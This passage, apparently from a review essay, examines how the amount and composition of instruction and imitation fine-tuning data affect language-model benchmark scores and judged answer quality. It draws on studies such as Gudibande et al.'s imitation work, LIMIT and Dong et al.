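The same models looked much worse on the benchmarks. As the imitation data increased, their accuracy on MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions stayed flat or fell below the base model's. Natural Questions consists of short factual questions answerable from Wikipedia, such as who sang a particular song, and a program checks whether the model's answer exactly matches an accepted one. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary Language Models* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), the final version of the study, added GSM8K, with the same result. Larger base models, by contrast, scored steadily higher on all four benchmarks.

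Gudibande and colleagues attribute the difference between ratings and benchmarks to the models learning ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge. To measure style, they compared the 13B models' answers with ChatGPT's answers to the same prompts. They used a second ChatGPT answer to each prompt to set a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Measure of style | Base model | 20M tokens | 80M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer |
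|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 67% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 42% | 48% | 55% |
| Word overlap with ChatGPT's answer | 19.5 | 40.4 | 41.9 | 42.5 | 49.2 |
| Correlation with ChatGPT's answer length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 98% |

Most of the change had happened by 20 million tokens. The shift to an authoritative tone was complete by then, and word overlap had risen about 70% of the way to its upper limit. The use of lists was still rising at 150 million. If raters respond mainly to these features, their ratings should also rise early and then flatten, as they did.

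In one example, a user asks how one family of reinforcement learning algorithms improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both give an overview, then a numbered list of differences, then a summary. ChatGPT's answer is mostly correct, while the imitation model's is wrong throughout but sounds just as confident. A crowd worker without training in the subject would have had trouble telling them apart.

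The evidence that the models copied ChatGPT's style is strong. Gudibande and colleagues also inferred that raters overlooked factual errors, by comparing ratings on one set of prompts with accuracy on different questions in a different format. They did not fact-check the rated answers or have experts rate them again. Their explanation is plausible, but a direct test would count the errors in the rated answers at each amount of training data and check whether the workers' choices changed with the count.

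In *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023), 18 human raters compared answers and also judged whether each was acceptable on its own, which required it to have no significant errors. A 7B model trained partly on GPT-written answers had a higher GPT-4 win rate than a 65B model trained only on human-written data, but the raters found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Asking about errors can therefore produce a different ranking of models than asking about preference.

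Copying ChatGPT's style had the clear benefit of reducing toxicity. ChatGPT often declines to write toxic text, and the imitation models became less toxic with more data on a benchmark that has models continue text that may turn offensive. Much of what developers want to change about toxic responses is their style.

### The 6,000 targeted examples

A much smaller dataset did raise accuracy on Natural Questions. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-and-answer pairs from the benchmark's validation set, which is separate from the test questions. They generated 6,000 new examples by repeatedly showing ChatGPT five of the pairs and asking for similar ones, with answers of a few words.

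| Training data | Natural Questions, 7B | Natural Questions, 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversation data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31, so the targeted data closed more than half of the 13B model's gap with it. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that copying a specific behavior is far more feasible than copying ChatGPT as a whole.

It's unclear how much of this gain comes from new knowledge. Six thousand trivia questions can cover only a small part of what the test covers, so the model probably didn't learn most of the tested facts from them. But it did practice answering in a few words, which helps on an exact-match test. Broad conversation data trains it to answer in full, conversational sentences, which can count as wrong even when they contain the correct answer. Gudibande and colleagues see fine-tuning as a lightweight way to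 train a model to extract knowledge it already has. On that view, the targeted examples improved extraction, and the conversations may have made it worse without erasing many facts.

Results from Wang and colleagues support this reading. They trained LLaMA models on ShareGPT data and tested them on TyDiQA, a question-answering benchmark in 11 languages, using a version that supplies a passage containing the answer. The 65B model's score fell from 56.8 to 31.6 after training. Lost facts can't explain such a drop, since the model needs little knowledge of its own for this task. Longer answers could explain it, because the score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, though weaker skills in languages other than English may also have contributed.

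The contrast between broad and targeted data is weaker for summarization. For the final version of the study, the team also trained models on ChatGPT's summaries of 200,000 online posts and tested them on news articles. This targeted data raised the 7B model's score for word overlap with human summaries from 22.1 to 29.2, while the broad conversation data raised it to 28.7. Gudibande and colleagues call the broad data's improvement slight, but at 7B it is over 90% as large as the targeted gain. Broad imitation data can evidently help on a benchmark when chat-style answers suit the task.

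### Why MMLU rose in only one of the studies

Gudibande and colleagues found no MMLU gain, while the score of Zheng and colleagues' Vicuna rose from 47.0 to 52.1. Both teams started from LLaMA-13B and used five worked examples per question.

Differences in scoring may explain some of this, but probably not all of it. On LMSYS's leaderboard, Koala-13B, a chat model from largely the same Berkeley team that ran the imitation study, scored 44.7 on MMLU, below the base model's 47.0 and well below Vicuna's 52.1. This suggests that the training is the cause. The comparison is imperfect, because LMSYS drew its MMLU scores from two evaluation tools and Koala may not be one of the models in the imitation study's curves.

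A third set of results comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained models on about 169,000 ShareGPT segments, or roughly 230 million tokens based on the average lengths they report.

| | Zheng and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Gudibande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ShareGPT-based dose | 370M tokens | about 230M tokens | 150M tokens |
| Passes over the data | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.002, with rescaled gradients |
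| Change in MMLU at 13B, five examples | +5.1 | +1.3 | No gain |

The gains follow the same order as the amounts of training. Multiplying tokens by passes gives about 1,100 million for Vicuna, 460 million for Wang and colleagues' model and 150 million for the largest imitation dose. Gudibande and colleagues may have stopped at a point where a 13B model gains very little on MMLU. This is a conjecture, since there are only three teams and they differ in several other ways. Zheng and colleagues' Alpaca-7B gained 4.9 points from just 4.4 million tokens, which also counts against a simple rule based on tokens.

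The learning rate, which sets the size of each training update, is another possible explanation. The value of 0.002 looks a hundred times larger than the others, but Gudibande and colleagues scaled each update by the size of the weight it changed, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. They also raised the learning rate from zero over the first 1,000 updates, or about 66 million tokens at 32 blocks of 2,048 tokens per update. If they used the same schedule for every dose, the 20-million-token model finished after about 300 updates, before the rate had reached a third of its maximum. Larger doses would then also have meant larger updates, which might have damaged existing abilities and pulled the benchmark curves down. Nobody has tested this by repeating the study with a fixed rate.

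The data may also have differed in content. Zheng and colleagues used only ShareGPT, while Gudibande and colleagues added other sources and removed repeated queries. ShareGPT users may have pasted in exam questions, and a larger collection would contain more of them. *Task Contamination* (2023) reports a search of the Alpaca and Vicuna training data for examples of standard benchmark tasks. Vicuna's data had 33 examples of a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, and Vicuna beat LLaMA on that task by 10.6%. Alpaca's data had none, and Alpaca beat LLaMA by 3.1%. The search covered classification tasks rather than MMLU, so it makes contamination a more credible explanation but doesn't confirm it.

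The format of the questions matters. Wang and colleagues tested the same models on MMLU with and without the five worked examples, and on TyDiQA without the supporting passage, so that the model had to recall the answer. The table gives scores before and after training on ShareGPT.

| Model | MMLU, no examples | MMLU, five examples | TyDiQA, no passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 31.5 → 44.5 | 33.8 → 39.5 | 9.0 → 7.2 |
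| LLaMA 13B | 42.3 → 49.3 | 46.4 → 47.7 | 11.5 → 7.1 |
| LLaMA 65B | 58.7 → 61.3 | 63.3 → 62.8 | 18.1 → 9.8 |

At 7B, the gain on MMLU is 13 points without worked examples and less than 6 with them. Gains also shrink as the base model grows, and at 65B the score with five worked examples falls slightly. Zheng and colleagues' dose curve is for a 7B model and Gudibande and colleagues' is for a 13B model, so part of the conflict between the curves comes from model size, but model size can't explain why Vicuna-13B gained five points.

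The last column fits the drop on Natural Questions. The same training raised most multiple-choice scores and lowered open recall, so a single model can produce results resembling those of both studies. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) helps explain how by tracking when facts become retrievable during pretraining. A fact that a model can retrieve in one kind of task often isn't yet available in another. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) also found consistent differences between ways of presenting the answer options for nearly all the models tested. An MMLU gain after fine-tuning may therefore mean that the model has become better at answering multiple-choice questions but gained little new knowledge.

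The scoring method also affects results within a single benchmark, HumanEval. Training on ShareGPT barely changed the score of Wang and colleagues' 13B model when it had one attempt per programming problem (16.2% before, 16.1% after), but raised it from 28.6% to 34.1% when one success in ten attempts was enough. Gudibande and colleagues reported only the single-attempt score, so their coding curve may have been flat despite a similar improvement.

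The papers show that MMLU scores rose with the amount of training data under one training recipe but not under another. None of them varied the number of passes, the learning rate, the data and the question format one at a time, so any explanation of the difference remains a guess. The most useful experiment would train LLaMA-13B on each team's data with each team's settings and score all four models with the same program. *How2Everything* (2026), a study of how-to instructions, suggests another check for format learning, which is to restrict the training data to certain topics and see whether the gains extend to others. If conversations about cooking raised MMLU scores in law and physics as much as conversations about those subjects did, the gains would come mostly from learning the test's format.

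Until someone runs such experiments, a developer can't assume that an academic benchmark will keep rising where ratings have leveled off. Gudibande and colleagues' benchmark curves were as flat as their human ratings, and some fell.

### The imitation result since 2023

The 2023 version of the imitation study called model imitation a false promise and said that closing the gap with ChatGPT would take an unwieldy amount of data or a better base model. The 2024 version kept the title but softened the conclusion, describing imitation as useful for teaching models to follow instructions and avoid toxic text, though short of its full promise. Wang and colleagues agreed that open models trained on existing data did not match the best commercial ones. But because their results varied so much between datasets, they expected significant gains from imitation data that covered a wide enough range of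 skills.

Practice has since moved in that direction. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) describes training on the outputs of stronger models as a dominant low-cost route to specialized capability, and reports that developers routinely train smaller open models on written-out reasoning from frontier models. This is closer to the 6,000 targeted examples than to the broad mix of conversations. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) found that stronger teachers often help, partly because they supply more usable training data. It also recommends first checking that the model performs better than it did before training, a test that the broad imitation models failed on Natural Questions.

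## MPT models and the match between training data and test

In both ShareGPT studies, ratings of open-ended answers leveled off early, but their results conflicted on whether benchmark scores kept rising. *LIMIT* (Jha, Havens and colleagues, 2023) found nearly the reverse with one of its models. The model's average benchmark score was as high after 1,000 training examples as after 56,200, but GPT-4 judged its answers to be much better after training on the larger set.

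Jha and colleagues fine-tuned MPT-7B and MPT-30B, open base models from MosaicML, separately on LIMA's 1,000 examples, a large instruction set, a random sample of that set, and the sample combined with LIMA. Random sampling changes the amount of data without changing its quality, unlike Zheng and colleagues' selection of conversations.

### Short answers and long ones

The 7B model was trained on Instruct-v1, which has 59,300 examples. About 15,000 come from Dolly, a human-written collection, and the rest from crowd workers' conversations with Anthropic's language models, so models wrote roughly three-quarters of the answers. The 30B model was trained on Instruct-v3, whose 56,200 examples include a filtered part of Instruct-v1 along with math problems, database queries and questions about long documents. Both sets were built with the implicit goal of raising benchmark scores.

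Instruct answers are usually shorter than a paragraph. In one example, the question is which of two instruments is string and which is percussion, and the answer is a single sentence. In a typical LIMA example, the question is whether to patent an algorithm without the money to defend the patent, and the two-paragraph answer covers deterrence, licensing, litigation funding and resale.

A random sample of 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3 contains about 780,000 tokens, close to LIMA's 750,000. But three-quarters of the tokens in Instruct-v3 come from four collections of questions about long documents, and most of those tokens are in the documents. The models were trained only on the answers, so LIMA gave them far more text to imitate.

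### How the suite computes a score

MosaicML's Eval Gauntlet combines 34 benchmarks in five categories: world knowledge, commonsense reasoning, language understanding, symbolic problem solving and reading comprehension. For questions with a short written answer, the response must begin with an accepted answer, so a correct response that opens with a friendly sentence fails. For multiple-choice questions, the program checks which option the model assigns the highest probability. A third type of test requires the model's most probable tokens to match the ending of a passage exactly.

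Guessing earns points on some of these benchmarks, so the suite rescales accuracy to measure performance above chance:

rescaled score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

In an example from Jha and colleagues, a model scores 30% where guessing would get 25%, so its rescaled score is (0.30 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25), or about 0.067. The suite averages these scores within each category, then averages the five categories.

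A benchmark's weight therefore doesn't depend on its number of questions. MMLU, with 14,042 questions, is one of six benchmarks under world knowledge and makes up a thirtieth of the overall score. A commonsense reasoning test with only 32 problems has the same weight. Each of the four reading benchmarks makes up a twentieth.

### Benchmark scores at two doses

The last column below gives the share of prompts on which GPT-4 chose a model's answer over that of the LIMA-trained model of the same size.

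| Model and training data | Suite average | Reading comprehension | MMLU | Chosen over LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, none | 0.333 | 0.380 | 28.0% | – |
| 7B, LIMA | 0.341 | 0.372 | 29.0% | – |
| 7B, 5,000 Instruct | 0.356 | 0.417 | 31.7% | 40.9% |
| 7B, all 59,300 Instruct | 0.360 | 0.434 | 31.6% | 45.3% |
| 7B, 5,000 Instruct + LIMA | 0.349 | 0.407 | 30.8% | 65.1% |
| 30B, none | 0.429 | 0.484 | 48.3% | – |
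| 30B, LIMA | 0.439 | 0.456 | 46.8% | – |
| 30B, 1,000 Instruct | 0.466 | 0.582 | 48.1% | 20.5% |
| 30B, all 56,200 Instruct | 0.461 | 0.602 | 50.2% | 39.3% |
| 30B, 1,000 Instruct + LIMA | 0.452 | 0.512 | 48.5% | 46.7% |

On the suite average, 5,000 random examples did about as well as the full set at 7B, and 1,000 did as well at 30B. Jha and colleagues got the same result when they swapped the two instruction sets between the models, which makes it less likely that the result came from a lucky sample.

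However, the average hides a gain on MMLU. At 30B, the random thousand left the MMLU score at the base model's level, and the full set raised it by about two points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.6 points, so the choice of test questions probably doesn't explain the gain. After rescaling and averaging, a two-point gain on MMLU adds less than 0.001 to the overall score.

On reading comprehension, by contrast, a thousand Instruct examples raised the 30B model's score by 0.098, and the other 55,200 added only 0.020. Training on LIMA lowered the score. This category accounts for the LIMA-trained 30B model's entire deficit against the model trained on the full Instruct set, since its average over the other four categories is slightly higher (0.435 against 0.426).

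A random sample of 1,000 examples from Instruct-v3 includes about 190 questions on long documents. That may be enough to teach a model to give a short answer based on a passage, after which more examples of the same kind add little. An early plateau on a benchmark can therefore reflect how quickly the model learned the answer format. Practice at finding answers in a passage may also have helped. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the 30B model's score rose from 75.7% to 85.2% after training on the random sample, even though ten worked examples in each prompt already showed the answer format.

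Some of the flatness may come from the benchmark suite. Databricks, MosaicML's parent company, later tested its benchmarks on five 3-billion-parameter models pretrained on increasing amounts of data. Scores on several benchmarks did not rise consistently with more pretraining, and some fell. Databricks removed all of these benchmarks. On MMLU, the models did no better than guessing. MPT-7B is larger, but its 28% on MMLU is also close to chance. An average that includes such tests will understate real differences between models trained on different amounts of alignment data.

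### GPT-4's choices

For the open-ended test, each model answered LIMA's 300 test prompts three times, and GPT-4 chose between pairs of answers. It preferred the LIMA-trained 30B model to the full-set model 60.7% of the time and to the random-thousand model 79.5% of the time. The two 7B Instruct models also lost to LIMA, by smaller margins.

The Instruct-trained 30B model did improve with more data by this measure, from 20.5% to 39.3%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the full-set model would therefore beat the random-thousand model about 71% of the time. With 300 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 4 points, so the choice of prompts is very unlikely to explain the 19-point rise, though it could explain the 4-point rise at 7B.

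LIMA's training and test prompts are similar, which might have given the LIMA-trained models an advantage. Jha and colleagues checked this with 300 test prompts from Instruct-v3, and GPT-4 still preferred LIMA to the models trained on Instruct alone, so similar prompts can't be the main reason for LIMA's success. A better explanation is the match between the form of answer a model learns to give and the form a test rewards. The LIMA-trained models tended to write longer answers with bullet points. GPT-4 saw no reference answer, so the procedure gave no special credit to a brief correct one, whereas the benchmarks often required brevity.

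Jha and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 may simply prefer more verbose answers, and they did not compare the lengths of preferred and rejected answers. Their procedure had no option for a tie, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one, and they discarded the few prompts (one to five out of 300) on which the answers came out equal. They fine-tuned each model only once on each dataset because of the cost.

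### Combining the two datasets

Jha and colleagues recommend training on both kinds of data. GPT-4 preferred the combined 7B model to the LIMA-trained one 65.1% of the time, and the combined 30B model 46.7% of the time. Both combined models also beat their base models on the suite. But at 30B, the combined model had less than a third of the reading comprehension gain that came from training on the random thousand, a shortfall that the suite average partly hides.

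The 7B result is surprising because the same 5,000 Instruct examples did worse than LIMA when used alone. The two kinds of data may complement each other, but the models also trained for different lengths of time. Jha and colleagues kept each model's best-scoring checkpoint (a version saved during training) on the suite. At that checkpoint, the LIMA-trained 7B model had trained on 4,000 examples, counting repeats, and the combined model on 24,000. The learning rate was still rising for the first 2,400 examples. The LIMA-trained model may therefore have been undertrained, in which case some of the 65.1% reflects longer training.

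*Signal and Noise* (2025) defines a benchmark's noise as its sensitivity to random variation between training steps. Keeping the best of several checkpoints turns some of that noise into an apparent gain. This also affects the benchmark comparison, where the 30B averages for the random thousand and the full set differ by only 0.005.

### Composition and size

Jha and colleagues conclude that a dataset's composition, rather than its size, determines performance. The 30B results allow a rough test of this claim. The LIMA model and the random-thousand model were trained on the same number of examples for the same number of passes, so only the content differed. The random-thousand and full-set models were trained on different amounts of the same kind of content.

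| Change in the 30B training data | Effect on suite average | Effect on GPT-4's preference, in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Instruct examples replaced by LIMA | −0.027 | +1.36 |
| 1,000 Instruct examples increased to 56,200 | −0.005 | +0.92 |

The composition of the training data had a larger effect than its size on both tests. Size had almost no effect on the suite average, but its effect on GPT-4's preference was about two-thirds as large as that of composition. The claim that size doesn't matter therefore fails on one of the study's two tests, unless the gain came from longer training. The full-set model saw about 19 times as many examples, counting repeats.

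The team also reported scores for too few dataset sizes to draw a curve. It made random subsets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples for the 7B model but reported scores only for the 5,000-example subset. For the 30B model, it compared 1,000 examples with 56,200. Scores could have peaked at 10,000 and then fallen, or risen steadily on some benchmarks while falling on others.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* reports an experiment that isolates composition better. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7B model for the same number of steps, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data from Chatbot Arena, where models write the answers. An LLM judge then compared each copy's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from the same website. The win rates were 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, and the MMLU scores were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Because the total amount of training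 was fixed, a plot of win rate against the number of Arena examples would look like a dose-response curve but would measure the effect of composition.

*Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) reports on more than a thousand models trained on ten datasets. With 1,000 examples from each dataset, FLAN, a collection of older language tasks rewritten as instructions, lowered scores on most benchmarks. The exception was Natural Questions, which FLAN includes. LIMA gave no substantial gains compared with two general datasets of model-written answers.

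But perplexity predicted improvement better than similarity in meaning between the training data and the benchmark did. Datasets with lower perplexity under the base model tended to help more. Harada and colleagues suggest that closeness in language and structure may matter more than a shared topic. This fits GPT-4's preference for LIMA-trained models on Instruct prompts, though perplexity compares the training data with the base model rather than with the test.

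### Training on the test task

Training can prepare a model for a benchmark without including any of the benchmark's questions. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) defines "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. The paper distinguishes this from contamination, where the training data contains the test questions, and doesn't consider it cheating. The Instruct datasets fit the definition because their makers built them partly to raise scores on this kind of benchmark.

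Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured the effect across 56 base models of different ages and sizes. They related accuracy *A* to pretraining compute *C* with

*A* = *α* max(0, log *C* − *c*) + *θN* + *r* + *ε*

where *c* marks the point at which scores begin to rise above chance, *r* is chance accuracy and *ε* is noise. *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so *θ* is the newer models' advantage at equal compute. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each, too small to distinguish from zero.

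Another of their experiments changed only the question format. ARC and HellaSwag, two benchmarks with four possible answers per question, normally test which answer the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant advantage under this scoring. When the team listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, newer models led by about as much as they do on MMLU. The content was the same, so their advantage must have come largely from handling multiple-choice questions better.

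One remedy is to give every model the same extra training before testing it. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this for 61 models on 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They measured how similarly the benchmarks ranked the models, using a coefficient that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Average agreement rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Agreement for the open version of Natural Questions, whose rankings had differed most from the others, rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

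A dose-response study could use the same method by giving the model at each dose identical practice on the benchmark's task. If the curve were then flat from the first dose, the original rise probably came from familiarity with the task. The method would be wrong for a developer who wants the alignment data itself to teach the format, because the practice would hide what that data taught. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary testing for models that are ready to deploy.

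Practice data can be hard to choose. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, found that accuracy on a math benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on which thousand examples they used for practice. Their alternative first uses reinforcement learning on one solved example to teach the model the format. It then trains the model on the benchmark's questions without their answers, rewarding it for matching its own most common answer.

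In published results, fine-tuned versions of a 7B math model led their base model by 27 points on average. The lead almost disappeared once all the models had received this second stage of training. That stage may teach more than format, so the result doesn't prove that the original gains came only from familiarity with the format. A model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, kept a consistent advantage.

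### More data in a format the model already knows

Once a model has learned the format, more examples can make it worse. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained Llama models on short factual questions and tested them with the same prompt templates. Accuracy rose as the training set grew from 60 to 240 examples, then fell. Models trained on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse than those trained on 240. The decline was steepest when the training examples contained facts that the base model didn't know. Ye and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random samples, so an unlucky choice of examples probably doesn't explain the decline.

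A shared format doesn't guarantee a gain either. Li and Wagle (2026), in *LLM-as-Jev*, fine-tuned a 4B model on human-labeled examples that required it to pick a numbered option. Trained only to recognize what users wanted, the model gained 7.7 points on sorting banking requests into 77 categories but lost 4 points on MMLU, which they presented in the same numbered format. The original model already scored 77.1% on MMLU in that format, so it had little to gain from learning to answer that way.

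## Separate curves for separate abilities

Averaging Li and Wagle's two results, on banking requests and MMLU, would have shown a gain of less than two points and hidden the loss on MMLU. Many studies of data quantity report averages like this, across several benchmarks or across a judge's grades for many kinds of prompt.

If an average gives ability *k* the weight *w*_k, a larger dose changes it by

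Δ(average) = Σ *w*_k Δ*s*_k

where Δ*s*_k is the change in the score for ability *k*. The sum is close to zero when no ability changes, but also when gains and losses cancel.

In *PhysFieldBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about physical fields for models that handle images as well as text, losses on some tasks offset much of the gain on others. When the fine-tuning set grew from 2,250 to 4,500 examples, overall accuracy rose only from 45.9 to 47.7, which looks like the start of a plateau. Accuracy on the 18 kinds of task covered in training rose from 52.6 to 58.2, while accuracy on the other tasks fell from 25.8 to 16.2. These figures imply that the covered tasks make up three-quarters of the overall score. If the two groups had counted equally, overall accuracy would have fallen by two points.

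*Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports a similar case. Doubling a mixed-quality set of reasoning examples left the average score almost unchanged, but math accuracy dropped by 4.92% while science and code scores improved slightly.

### Math, code and conversation

Dong, Yuan and colleagues (2023) drew a separate curve for each of three abilities in *How Abilities in Large Language Models are Affected by Supervised Fine-tuning*. They fine-tuned LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 33 billion parameters on a math, code or conversation dataset, using 1/256, 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 or all of it. The math dataset has 110,142 worked solutions to about 7,500 GSM8K training questions, the code dataset is Code Alpaca, and the conversations come from ShareGPT. Language models wrote most of the answers in all three datasets.

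Each cell with two scores gives the 7B model first and the 33B model second.

| Share | Math examples | GSM8K | Code examples | HumanEval | Conversations | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/256 | 430 | 12.7 / 29.2 | 78 | 5.5 / 14.0 | 336 | 4.00 / 2.30 |
| 1/64 | 1,720 | 22.7 / 44.6 | 312 | 9.1 / 18.6 | 1,344 | 5.11 / 5.99 |
| 1/16 | 6,883 | 35.9 / 54.6 | 1,251 | 12.2 / 22.0 | 5,378 | 5.61 / 6.17 |
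| 1/4 | 27,535 | 43.4 / 56.1 | 5,005 | 11.6 / 25.6 | 21,515 | 5.85 / 6.66 |
| All | 110,142 | 49.1 / 57.9 | 20,022 | 18.4 / 26.8 | 86,060 | 5.88 / 6.63 |

The paper's abstract states that math and code improve consistently with more data, whereas general abilities "plateau after roughly a thousand samples". But the results section describes the conversation curve as rising almost without interruption, though slowly after 1/64 of the data. The scores support the second description. Beyond 1,344 conversations, MT-Bench scores rose by another 0.77 points at 7B, 0.89 at 13B and 0.64 at 33B, leveling off only at around 21,500.

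Dong and colleagues' curve suggests an MT-Bench score of about 5.4 for 3,000 random conversations, compared with 5.95 for Vicuna's 3,000 selected ones. The two teams used different training settings, but the gap makes it more likely that careful selection compensated for the small size of Vicuna's set, a possibility the Vicuna experiment left open.

The math curve also flattens when the model is large. Increasing the data from 6,883 to 110,142 examples raised the 7B model's GSM8K score by 13 points and the 33B model's by only 3. Part of the reason may be that the amount of data is measured in solutions rather than questions. If each question has the same number of solutions, a quarter of the dataset includes about 98% of the questions, so using the rest mostly adds more solutions to questions the model has already seen.

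When the dataset is small, the number of training updates may matter as much as the number of examples. The paper gives a batch size of 16 in one place and 128 in another, so three passes over 336 conversations take either 63 updates or about eight. The 33B model scored 2.30 with 336 conversations, well below the 7B model, as one would expect if it had barely begun to learn the format. Some of the improvement between 336 and 1,344 conversations may therefore come from more updates.

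### One ability on two tests

Each ability in Dong and colleagues' study has its own dataset and its own kind of test, and only the conversation test relies on GPT-4's grades. If the conversation curve flattens first, the cause could be the ability, the data or the judge's scale, and the study's design can't separate these causes.

The 7B math and code models were each tested on a second benchmark. The math models' scores on GSM8K rose by 36 points from the smallest to the largest amount of math data. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the same models' scores rose from 2.0% to 4.4%. Someone with only the MATH scores would probably have concluded that more math data hardly helps.

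For code, MBPP, a set of beginner-level Python problems, gives a smoother curve than HumanEval. MBPP scores were 15.8, 15.8, 16.6, 18.8 and 21.6, while HumanEval scores dipped from 12.2% to 11.6% at the fourth dose. Dong and colleagues suggest that the smaller models' irregular curves reflect a mismatch between Code Alpaca and HumanEval, but this dip is a difference of one problem and doesn't need that explanation.

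The team also trained models on all three datasets together, taking the same share of each. At each dose, a single model then has three scores that can be averaged. The last column below shows this average for the 7B model, with MT-Bench multiplied by ten to put it on a similar scale.

| Total examples | GSM8K | HumanEval | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 844 | 14.8 | 11.4 | 4.11 | 22.4 |
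| 3,376 | 25.8 | 14.6 | 5.27 | 31.0 |
| 13,512 | 33.0 | 9.2 | 5.22 | 31.4 |
| 54,055 | 42.0 | 9.1 | 5.48 | 35.3 |
| 216,224 | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 39.9 |

The average barely moves between 3,376 and 13,512 examples, even though math gains seven points. A study that stopped at 13,512 examples might have reported a plateau. Code falls by nine problems, which could be chance, but even a chance fall would hide the math gain in the average.

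The conversation curve also depends on what else is in the training data. When the 7B model trained on all the math and code examples plus a growing share of the conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 4.69 to 5.76, and more than half of that gain came after 1,344 conversations. When the model trained on conversations alone, about 40% of the gain came after that point.

### Ten abilities in Chinese

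In *Dynamics of Instruction Tuning*, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared more abilities under a common design. Their dataset, DoIT, has over 40,000 Chinese examples in ten categories: biology, history, Chinese language, code generation, creative writing, dialogue understanding, role-play, logical reasoning, step-by-step math and ethics. Two annotators had to approve each example, and between 22.8% and 98.3% passed, depending on the category. Although people curated the data, they did not write every answer. The role-play examples, for instance, came from BELLE, a project that used ChatGPT to generate training data.

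For the dose curves, the team trained Chinese versions of LLaMA on 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,000 examples from each of ten categories, for totals of 10 to 10,000. The team chose the best version of each model using 100 validation questions per category and reported its score on 100 others.

Scores in code generation, biology and history improved steadily with more data and larger models. Creative writing scores improved quickly and then leveled off. Ethics and role-play scores stayed roughly flat across all data amounts and model sizes.

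These results depend heavily on the scoring method. Where a question has one correct answer, a program compares the model's answer with it. For open-ended questions, people wrote corrupted versions of the reference answer. In one role-play example, a character recommends Billie Holiday's jazz, and the corrupted version changes this to Justin Bieber's jazz. Other corrupted versions are well written but ignore the instruction. The model gets a point if it assigns the reference answer a lower perplexity than every corrupted version.

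The model writes nothing in the creative-writing test, so a plateau there means it stopped getting better at preferring accurate, relevant text to a corrupted alternative. Its own stories or advertisements may have kept improving. But the method can't be the only reason for the flat curves, because Song and colleagues list code generation among the open-ended abilities, and that curve rose.

The later version of the study, *Dynamics of Instruction Fine-Tuning for Chinese Large Language Models*, presented in 2025, tests two abilities on newer models. Increasing the logical reasoning data from 2,000 to 4,000 examples raised Qwen1.5-7B's score from 26 to 37, while the 14B model scored 34 with 2,000. For continuing a novel, five times as much data changed the 7B model's score from 53 to 52, while the 14B model scored 62. Baichuan2 models showed much the same pattern. By this measure, a developer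 who wants better fiction would do better to spend money on a larger model than on more examples.

### Model-written data and the match to the test

Song and colleagues ran the same comparison with up to 41,000 examples that combined Alpaca's prompts, GPT-4's answers and ChatGPT's translation into Chinese. The average score stopped improving after 2,560 examples, and many abilities stayed near the level of random guessing. Adding model-written data to the 40,000 curated examples helped only when the amount added was small. On AGIEval, a benchmark of exam questions, the 7B model scored 37.6 with no model-written data, 39.2 with 2,560 examples and 34.4 with 41,000.

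The 2023 version concludes that human-curated data strongly outperforms synthetic data. It did on these tests, but the curated training examples came from the same sources as the test questions, and several categories consist of exam questions. Alpaca's prompts don't match the tests in this way. The team also tested three subjects outside the ten categories, but these were professional qualification exams with only 40 questions each. A fairer comparison would have GPT-4 answer the prompts in DoIT, so that only the source of the answers differed.

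### What the flat ethics curve measures

The ethics examples come from the human-value section of *Chinese Open Instruction Generalist* (2023), a collection of Chinese training data. One prompt asks how to respond to people who admire Western culture and consider Chinese culture conservative and outdated. The reference answer recommends keeping an open mind, respecting differences and learning from the strengths of other cultures.

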